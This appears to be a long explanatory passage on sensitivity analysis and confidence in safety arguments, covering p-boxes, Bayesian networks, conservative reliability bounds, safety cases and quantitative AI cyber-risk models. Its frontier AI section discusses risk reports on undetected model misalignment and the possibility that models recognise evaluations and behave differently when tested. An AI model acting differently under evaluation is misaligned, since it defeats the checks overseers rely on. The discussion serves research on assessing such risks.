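The order of the first three inputs is the same however the analyst pinches them, but the last three could change places. Derivatives would have given a very different ranking, because the derivative for wave steepness could be as high as 29, compared with at most 0.46 for the model factor. Wave steepness is a small number that the engineers know fairly well, whereas the model factor could be anything from 3.0 to 5.2.

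The area between the curves is an imperfect guide for safety decisions because it covers the whole range of outcomes. A study might greatly reduce the area around typical outcomes but leave the bound on the probability of failure near 0.044. An engineer could pinch the inputs again and record that bound instead. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (2017) takes another approach by extending Sobol indices to inputs described by p-boxes.

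### Sets of probabilities in Bayesian networks

The entries in a Bayesian network can also be intervals. The network then represents a set of probability distributions, and its output is a range. *Sensitivity analysis for bayesian networks with interval probabilities* (Tolo, Patelli and Beer, 2017) describes the obvious way to find this range, which is to run the network with every combination of lowest and highest values. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain entry, so seven entries need 128 runs and 13 need 8,192. This makes the method infeasible for a network with thousands of uncertain entries.

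The brain tumour network has seven uncertain entries, which is still a manageable number. For the patient with raised calcium and no coma, varying one entry at a time across the specialists' plausible interval kept the probability of a tumour between 5.0% and 27.5%, and the doctor would have ordered a scan in every case. If all seven entries can vary together, the probability can be anywhere from 0.4% to 68%. The doctor would send the patient home at 0.4% and treat at once at 68%.

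Tolo and colleagues warn that such wide answers may not help a decision-maker, and look for the inputs that would narrow them at the lowest cost. In the tumour network, the best entry to refine is the probability of a tumour in patients with metastatic cancer. Fixing it at its nominal value of 20% narrows the answer to between 1.8% and 46%. This rules out immediate treatment, but the doctor still cannot be sure that the scan is necessary.

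### Testing a result against a class of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis applies the same idea to priors. The analyst chooses a class of reasonable priors, updates each with the same evidence, and reports the lowest and highest results. In one common class, most of the weight stays on a chosen prior and the rest can follow any distribution. Suppose the engineers who saw 1,000 demands without a failure give 90% of the weight to the uniform prior and let the other 10% follow any distribution. The expected failure probability, which was 0.001 under the uniform prior alone, can now be anywhere from 0.000009 to 0.003. It is lowest when the 10% is placed on a failure probability of zero and highest when it is placed on about 0.004.

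Choices other than the prior also need testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists two that can affect the result, the statistical model of how failures occur and the quantity that the analyst reports.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish robust analysis from conservative analysis. A robust analysis measures the gap between the lowest and highest answers, and a small gap means the choice of prior hardly matters. A conservative analysis checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable. The gap above is large, since the highest value is more than 300 times the lowest, but an assessor who needs a failure probability below 0.01 can still accept the system because even the highest value meets that requirement.

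### Doubt about a claimed failure probability

Conservative analysis is especially useful when an expert can state only one point of a distribution, such as "I am 90% confident that this system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000." Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out what follows from such a statement. Let p be the unknown failure probability, y the claimed limit on it, and x the doubt, meaning the probability that p is above y. The chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand is the expected value of p. It has two parts:

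1. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true. Then p is at most y, so this part contributes at most (1 − x)y.
2. With probability x, the claim is false. The expert has said nothing about how bad the system might then be, so p could be as high as 1. This part contributes at most x.

Adding them gives

expected failure probability ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

No smaller bound is possible, because a distribution with probability 1 − x at y and probability x at 1 is consistent with the expert's statement and reaches the bound.

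For the expert above, x = 0.1 and y = 0.001, so the bound is 0.101, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. Making the claim 100 times stronger, with y = 0.00001, lowers the bound only to 0.100, while halving the doubt to 0.05 lowers it to 0.051.

This is a problem for reasoning that assessors have used in practice. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, describe the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Some of the discussion seemed to be based on the assumption that reasonable confidence in the stronger figure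 made it safe to treat the weaker one as true. Under the bound, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. For a requirement of one in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a still stronger claim, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who expressed such confidence.

The bound is harsh because it assumes that a system that misses its target fails every time. If the expert could also rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the worst value of p would be 0.1 and the bound would fall from 0.101 to 0.011. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such limits are possible but consider them harder to defend.

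### When the bounds are too wide

The usual objection to all these methods is that their bounds are too wide to guide a decision. The running example's interval of 0.001 to 0.8 spans the limit, the tumour network allows all three treatments, and Bishop and colleagues concede that the x + y − xy bound is too conservative to be useful on its own. Always preparing for the worst case would mean shutting down almost any system that nobody has tested thoroughly.

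Defenders reply that the width of the answer reflects what is known. Narrowing it would require more information about the system, and assuming a uniform distribution does not provide any. Salako and Muhammad discuss an extreme case, in which an assessor states only the probability that the software has no faults. If the software then fails once, the lowest possible probability of future success is zero, however many demands it has handled correctly. They call it "misguided" to dismiss this bound as too conservative, because nothing the assessor has stated rules it out.

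Wide bounds can still make a decision clear if the whole range is above or below the limit. Ferson and Tucker say they find this surprisingly often, even when the inputs are very uncertain.

The reply is less convincing when the analyst has left out things that people know. Ferson and Tucker acknowledge that a p-box often includes distributions that an expert would reject as far-fetched. Bloomfield and colleagues report an experiment in which 12 specialists judged a safety system. Most fell into a group that was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01. From that statement alone, the upper bound on the expected failure probability is 0.109. But the specialists had given fuller distributions, which implied an expected failure probability of about 0.01. Asking for a second or third point on the distribution may therefore narrow the bound a great deal, provided the experts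 have reasons for their answers.

### How failure-free operation narrows the bound

Evidence from operation can narrow the bound quickly. A system that has successfully handled even one demand does not always fail, so the worst case behind x + y − xy no longer applies.

It would be a mistake to take that worst case as the prior and update it. All the doubt would be on p = 1, so a single success would remove it entirely. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a prior which is pessimistic before testing can produce optimistic conclusions afterwards. The assessor must instead look for the prior that gives the worst answer after the evidence. Bishop and colleagues proved that this prior still has only two points, with probability 1 − x at y and probability x at some value z. After n demands without failure, the expected failure probability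 is

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

and the bound is the highest value this can take for any z. The worst z is a compromise. A system with a very high z would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a low z is not much worse than the expert claimed. For x = 0.1 and y = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Demands without failure | Worst value of z | Bound on the expected failure probability |
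|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.00104 |

A hundred successes reduce the bound by a factor of about 70, but the bound cannot fall below the original claim of 0.001. The expert said only that p is probably below 0.001, so the worst-case prior puts all the probability the expert gave to that range at 0.001.

One way past this floor is to argue that the system may have no relevant faults. Evidence that the software is simple and formally verified can support this belief, whereas evidence that a faulty program fails extremely rarely is hard to find. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 90% confident that p is below 0.0005. After 1,000 successes, the bound is 0.00054. If the 90% includes a 50% chance that the software is free of faults, the bound falls to 0.00019.

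Strigini and Povyakalo show that the probability that a system has no faults can be the only prior information needed to predict its reliability. If there is a 50% chance that a safety system in a fleet of cars has no faults, and the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the chance of a second year without a failure is above 80% even in the worst case.

A conservative assessment can require much more testing than one that uses a convenient prior. Salako and Muhammad ask how many failure-free demands would justify a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p and allow any distribution within each range. This raises the answer to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. About nine-tenths of that testing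 is therefore needed only because the assessment no longer assumes the prior's shape within each range.

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble future use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the independence assumption. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence in the software rises and then falls towards zero, whereas an assessor who assumed independence would become almost certain. A very long run of successes may mean that the tests were too alike to reveal failures.

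A change of setting also limits how much confidence past operation can provide. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. With no earlier record, the worst-case confidence in its safety is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting, where adverse situations were more common, raises this only to about 0.899. Confidence levels off there, at a ceiling that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs.

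Developers can gather evidence from the new setting without exposing many people to an unproven system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages. The early stages limit the possible harm, and safe operation in each stage tightens the worst-case prediction for the next.

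## Confidence numbers in safety arguments

The x + y − xy bound starts from an expert's doubt about a single claim. A full safety case contains many claims, so a single figure for confidence in its conclusion has to combine the doubts about all of them. That figure depends on how large the doubts are and how they are related.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is usually structured as a tree, with a claim at the top such as "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Arguments divide this claim into smaller and smaller claims, until evidence such as a test report can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls the claims "goals" and the evidence "solutions".

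Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a hypothetical safety case in which an AI developer claims that it could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. A "side-claim" is that these activities follow one another without delay, because otherwise each could finish on time and the total could still exceed a week. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and another side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. A reviewer might object that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure, which is the kind of objection safety engineers call a defeater.

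Confidence is the probability someone assigns to a claim being true. It is separate from any probability within the claim. For example, a developer can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in a million. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can make a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker claim and defend it with higher confidence.

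### Multiplying the confidences

Suppose the top claim needs 20 supporting claims to be true, and an assessor is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. At 95% each, it is 0.36.

Without the independence assumption, the overall confidence could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. It is 0.80 if no two claims can be false together, because the 20 doubts of 1% then add up to 20%. It is 0.99 if all the claims would be false for the same reason, such as a faulty test rig.

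| Confidence in each of 20 claims | Lowest possible confidence in all 20 | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

When the doubts are small, assuming they are independent gives nearly the same total as the worst case, so an assessor can add them up with little loss of accuracy. When they are larger, the total depends almost entirely on how the doubts are related.

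Barrett and colleagues tried both multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts on a seven-component fragment of a safety case. By either method, 95% confidence in the fragment requires 99.3% confidence in every component. They think developers would find this very hard, especially where a component depends on a judgement about the future. A complete case is much larger, and if it had 100 components, each would need 99.95% confidence.

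If one of the claims is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, but the system may be safe anyway. A confidence of 0.82 therefore does not mean an 18% chance of an accident.

Some claims have two separate arguments behind them, either of which would be enough. If an assessor is 90% confident in each argument and the arguments are independent, the confidence that at least one holds is 99%. If both would fail for the same reason, it is 90%. Assuming independence when the arguments share a weakness therefore overstates confidence in the claim, whereas the same assumption understates confidence in an argument that needs every one of its claims to hold.

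### Bayesian networks and belief functions

Real arguments are rarely strictly "all of these" or "any of these". *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) treats the tree as a Bayesian network and gives each piece of evidence two numbers. The first, x, is the confidence that the evidence is correct, and the second, v, is how strongly it would support the claim if it were. When each piece supports the claim separately, the paper combines the pieces with the noisy-OR, as in the liver and bile networks. Each link is now x × v, and the leak is the confidence in the claim from other sources.

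In their example, the claim is that a complex algorithm is correct. Engineers are 90% confident that they ran and recorded the tests properly, but the tests cover only a small part of what the algorithm might do, so v is 0.17. A correct formal proof would fully establish the claim (v = 1), but nobody has checked the proof, and confidence in it is 50%. With no other support, confidence in the claim is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.58. Becoming certain of the test records would raise this only to 0.585. The engineers should check the proof instead, because that would raise confidence to 1 if the proof is right and lower it to 0.15 if it is wrong.

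For claims that need every part to hold, Hobbs and colleagues use a noisy-AND:

confidence = (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − x₁)v₁] × [1 − (1 − x₂)v₂] × …

Here k is the doubt that remains even if every part is certain. It is set to 0.1 for the claim that a system's hazards are under control, which has two parts, that engineers have identified all the hazards and that they have dealt with each one. More work on those parts can't raise confidence in the claim above 0.9. To go higher, the engineers would have to improve the reasoning that connects the parts to the claim.

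A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "undecided". The share for "true" is called the belief in the claim, and the shares for "true" and "undecided" add up to its plausibility.

Suppose one report assigns 0.6 to "true" and leaves 0.4 undecided, and a second assigns 0.5 to "true" and leaves 0.5 undecided. Dempster's rule multiplies each share in the first report by each share in the second. The result is undecided only where both reports are undecided, so the undecided share falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the belief in "true" rises to 0.8. MYCIN's formula X + Y(1 − X), with X = 0.6 and Y = 0.5, gives the same result.

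If the second report instead assigns its 0.5 to "false", the contradictory pairing has a share of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rule discards this pairing and scales up the rest, which gives 0.43 for "true", 0.29 for "false" and 0.29 undecided. Like MYCIN's formula, the rule assumes that the reports are independent, so entering the first report twice by mistake would raise the belief in "true" from 0.6 to 0.84.

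### One weakness in several branches

Once a tree has numbers, an analyst can change each one to see which affects the top claim most. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar way to decide which defeaters (objections to the argument) to investigate first, based on how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument's logic and confidence in the top claim, and how much work it would take to resolve.

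Changing one number at a time misses anything that affects several branches. Hobbs and colleagues started from a real example, in which a company issued a safety case and then found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. That cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but the tests were in different branches, and nothing in the tree connected them.

The effect can be large. Suppose the same engineer approved the reports behind 10 of the 20 claims in the earlier example, and she turns out to be careless, so confidence in each of those claims should be 0.8 instead of 0.99. Lowering just one of these confidence numbers reduces the product from 0.82 to 0.66, while lowering all 10 reduces it to 0.10.

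Hobbs and colleagues therefore add notes to each piece of evidence, recording who produced it, who approved it and when, how long it is, and what equipment was used. They tried this on an invented but realistic safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 pieces of evidence. A program looked for suspicious patterns, such as documents that nobody had approved. It flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer called Jane Green had approved less than three hours after receiving it. The program then reduced confidence in everything else she had approved, which was nearly all the verification reports, and confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%.

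The two decimal places mean little, because the fall depends on how far the program lowers confidence in her other approvals, and Hobbs and colleagues do not report that amount. It is more important that the company knows whose competence to check before it issues the safety case. Hobbs and colleagues admit that entering the notes by hand was tedious, although a company could take most of them from its document system. Staff could also defeat the check by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it. The program can find only connections that somebody has recorded, so it would not discover from names and serial numbers that two teams had learned the same wrong method from the same textbook.

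### Deciding when a safety case needs revision

Systems often change years after engineers write the safety case, when it is hard to tell which parts of the argument a change affects. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat calculate in advance how much worse each component could get before the argument fails. These limits are switching values for the basic events of a fault tree.

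Jaradat and colleagues use a standard textbook example, a system for braking an aircraft's wheels. A two-channel computer sends the braking commands, and the requirement is that faults in the computer cause the loss of those commands on fewer than 33 flights per million. The rate calculated from the fault tree is currently 1.5 per million. For each basic event, they find the largest increase in its probability that would keep the total within the limit if nothing else changed. In a follow-up paper, *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*, Jaradat and Bate let the probabilities of all the events increase together and divide the margin among them. The table gives each tolerable increase as a multiple of the present probability.

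| Basic event | Present probability, per million flights | Tolerable increase if nothing else changes | Tolerable increase if all events get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor wrongly reports a failure | 0.8 | 39 times | 21 times |
| Switch sticks between its two positions | 0.65 | 48 times | 21 times |
| Power supply of one channel fails | 67.5 | about 2,000 times | 3.7 times |
| Switch sticks in the first position | 13 | about 11,000 times | 3.7 times |

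(For the last event, Jaradat and colleagues print 51,182 times, which does not match their own probabilities.)

Either of the first two events can cause the loss of braking commands alone, so they have the smallest margins in the first analysis. A failed power supply does so only together with another failure, so its margin seems enormous. But the two channels have similar power supplies, so a change to one will probably mean a change to the other. The chance of losing both channels is the product of their separate chances, so if each becomes 4.7 times as likely to fail, losing both becomes 22 times as likely, which uses up the whole margin.

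Jaradat and colleagues record each margin in a "safety contract" and attach it to the relevant goal in the safety argument. The contract guarantees that the total stays within the limit if four conditions hold: only the named event gets worse, it gets worse by no more than the stated amount, its failures remain independent of the others, and the logic of the fault tree stays the same. If a later change meets these conditions, the engineers update the number and leave the argument unchanged. Otherwise, they know which goals to re-examine.

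The contracts themselves need careful checking. The sample contract for the monitor mistakenly gives the highest tolerable probability (32.3 per million) instead of the highest tolerable increase (31.5 per million). An engineer who relied on it could put the system about 2% over its limit.

### Testing the methods for combining confidence

Engineers have often measured the failure rates in a fault tree, but they have no such data for confidence in an argument. Graydon and Holloway examined whether the published methods for calculating that confidence can be trusted. Of the 12 methods they found, five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or one of its relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they looked for a case in which it gave an implausible answer, keeping the settings as close as possible to the inventors' own example to avoid the objection that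 they had misused it. They found such cases for nine methods. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

One of the nine methods, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores evidence as sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, as in Dempster-Shafer theory. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that a system controls all of its 21 hazards. The evidence for each of the first 20 is a formal verification, which scores 0.8 for sufficiency. The evidence for the last is a fault tree and some tests. They then supposed that the verification for hazard 20 had been discredited and lowered its sufficiency to 0.05. Finally, they kept the discredited evidence but described the first 19 hazards as one.

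| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, evidence for hazard 20 discredited | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| As above, with the first 19 hazards merged | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The printed scores match a simple average over the hazards. The fault tree and tests combine to a sufficiency of 0.815, so the second row is (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Discrediting the evidence for one hazard barely lowers the average, and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. But an uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident however well engineers control the other 20.

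In the third row the score falls to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same as in the second. Graydon and Holloway object that how an analyst divides up the hazards should not matter this much. They are right, but the drop seems to be this large because of a mistake in the weights. The figure equals (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21, which means that each of the three remaining hazards kept a weight of 1/21 and the missing 18/21 counted as uncertainty. With weights of one-third, the sufficiency would be 0.555 and the uncertainty 0.075. Merging the hazards would still lower the score considerably for no good reason, but the method would probably still rate the argument as acceptable.

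Another of their tests was in effect a sensitivity analysis. In a method based on a Bayesian network, they lowered the confidence that engineers had identified all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Insensitivity is usually good news, but here it reveals a fault in the network, because someone with almost no confidence that the list of hazards is complete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

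The inventors had little evidence that their methods worked. Most offered a single example with a plausible result. One pair had 31 master's students judge the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The method's answers differed from the students' by about the same amount. This is encouraging, but the pair had used the same students' answers to set up the method, so it was bound to fit them fairly well.

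Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results, and so should people who write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Over the long run, systems with low scores should have more accidents than systems with high scores. This last test would be the most convincing but the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

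### Whether to use numbers at all

Barrett and colleagues chose the Assurance 2.0 method partly because its developers, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, had an answer to these criticisms. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence is strong enough, then look for defeaters, and calculate probabilities only if the case passes. With the discredited evidence for hazard 20, they would have stopped before the calculation. The calculations are also deliberately conservative.

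Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them only to compare versions of an argument or decide where to do more work. Hobbs and colleagues similarly treat the confidence levels as starting points to vary, and report ratios instead of absolute values.

That use is more modest, but it still requires the comparisons to be right. In another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a Bayesian network gave identical results for two systems, even though one had more than 100,000 times the risk of the other. The network modeled how often failures happen separately from how severe they are, so it could not represent whether the severe failures were the frequent ones.

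Many practitioners would rather not use confidence numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a body of qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. Graydon and Holloway add that a poorly supported number can be worse than an equally poorly supported verbal judgement, because readers tend to trust the number more.

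Doubts about individual claims still accumulate when confidence is judged in words instead of numbers. Assurance 2.0 treats a claim as true once the evidence for it is strong enough. A reviewer who accepts 20 claims, each with 95% confidence, may have only 36% confidence that all of them are true, and will not notice unless someone multiplies the numbers. Rough numbers are useful for catching this accumulation and for finding weak points, but much less useful for deciding whether a safety case passes.

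The same method includes a check on how much the evidence changed confidence in the claim. A test that raised confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 contributed a lot, but if confidence was already 0.94 before the test, the test contributed almost nothing. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first piece. Repeating a similar test therefore adds less than running a different kind of test.

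### Frontier AI

Confidence is especially hard to assess for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on a detailed specification and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it. The model may also change without notice to a company that has built a product on it, and a confidence figure for the earlier version may not apply to the new one.

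Barrett and colleagues tried to make the starting numbers more reproducible by asking language models, instead of human experts, to estimate them. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds. Other people can rerun a panel of models and examine its reasoning more easily than they could with human experts. But Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable, so reproducible numbers can still be wrong.

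Feakins and colleagues think the problem begins before anyone assigns a number. They point to a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues expanded the same claim for their example. Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. Some authors consider only harms of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which leaves it unclear whether a model with a badly specified goal is itself a hazard or becomes one only when it causes that much damage. They note that most of the risk analysis is qualitative. If a hazard is missing from the tree, raising the confidence in every other branch to 100% does not account for it.

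Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades such claims in words. For example, it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Four lines of support each make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment.

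Two "unlikely"s and two "somewhat unlikely"s add up to "very unlikely" only if they are independent enough. Suppose the two terms mean 15% and 30%, and each line of support on its own would move someone from even odds to that figure. If all four are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply and the probability falls to about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same assumption, the others add nothing to the strongest one and the probability stays at 15%. One possible shared assumption is that models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

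Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

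Agreement of this kind may not last. Suppose an assessor thinks any one of three things would prevent a catastrophe, and assigns a probability of 95% that the model is too weak to cause one, 50% that the safeguards would stop it, and 30% that the model is well aligned. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 1.8%. Once a more capable model is strong enough to cause a catastrophe, that probability rises to 35%, even though the safeguards and training are no worse. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the safeguard and alignment figures would not reveal this.

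People can also agree about the risk without agreeing on what a developer should do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders cannot yet properly audit such judgements, because AI companies do not make standard, structured claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute.

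### What regulators ask for

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that operators should study how sensitive an analysis and its conclusions are to the assumptions, the data and the methods of calculation. This principle appears in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which ONR inspectors use to judge safety cases. It covers more than varying the inputs, because changing the method can reveal errors that no change in the numbers would. The principle does not require operators to estimate the probability that the safety argument is correct.

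The British nuclear industry also warns its engineers against excessive caution. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* explains that combining cautious values for several inputs can produce a very unrealistic result without the analyst realising it, and lists sensitivity analysis as one remedy.

Other British rules concern keeping the case up to date. Jaradat and Bate quote railway regulations from 1994 that required operators to revise a safety case whenever its contents would otherwise become inaccurate or incomplete. They also quote a defence standard under which engineers should check any change in how a system is used against the assumptions in its safety case. Jaradat and Bate say that standards offer little advice on how to do this, and they propose safety contracts as a way to do it.

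In some industries, standards specify how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software as examples. An engineer who follows such a standard can argue that the system meets the associated failure probability, without estimating confidence in every claim. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers must decide for themselves how much confidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues note that developers do this mainly through voluntary commitments and safety levels of their own design.

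## Quantitative models of AI risk

A developer can try to estimate how much harm an AI model would cause, instead of judging how convincing a safety argument is. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a general method for this in December 2025. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The study includes an analysis of its own uncertainty, but that analysis does not cover several of the study's assumptions.

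### From experts' estimates to a yearly loss

For each kind of attack, the basic formula is

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 small businesses a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The yearly loss is $20 million. If AI raises these four numbers to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the loss triples to $60 million. (These figures are invented.)

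The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and stealing data. If an attacker can try several ways of completing a step, the researchers combine their probabilities with the noisy-OR formula, which treats the ways as independent.

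The researchers first estimate the risk without AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and expert review. There is no data on how much AI changes each number, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ask experts to imagine an AI model that can solve a particular task but nothing harder, and to estimate how often attackers with full access to that model would complete a given step. The cyber study uses Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts consider five tasks of increasing difficulty from each.

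For every estimate, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. A program then fits a curve to these answers. Probabilities get a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attempts get a PERT distribution, a kind of Beta distribution stretched between two limits, a and b. Its peak is at the best guess, m, and its mean is

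(a + 4m + b) / 6.

A best guess of 20 attempts with limits of 10 and 60 therefore has a mean of 25.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation of a Bayesian network in which arrows run from the benchmark results to the inputs that depend on them. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's curves. This keeps an expert's optimism or pessimism consistent across the inputs, which can change the result greatly. Suppose one expert puts all four inputs at twice some middle value and another puts them all at half. Runs that use one expert for all four inputs give either 16 times the middle loss or one-sixteenth of it, and average 8.0 times. Runs that pick an expert separately for each input average only 2.4 times.

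The output is a distribution for the average yearly loss. It represents the experts' uncertainty about that average and excludes chance variation from year to year.

### Human experts and simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which moderately skilled criminals attack small businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The scenario has ten inputs, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the group and revise them.

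The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that a probability of 50% can at most double, whereas an estimate of damage has no upper limit.

They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation was 0.38 on average but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some of the ranges used in the simulation may be much too narrow or too wide. Some individual answers were also odd. For example, one expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

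Because human experts are scarce and slow, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. They had it make estimates as each of five imaginary specialists, and a human expert then checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

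The agreement on probabilities does little to make the total reliable, because the formula multiplies three quantities. If each were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the study, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, and nobody knows which group is more accurate.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They may have had good reasons to agree, but all five were the same language model, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the five descriptions may have been too similar. The prompt also said that a model able to solve a harder task could solve the easier ones too, but some estimates gave a smaller effect for a harder task.

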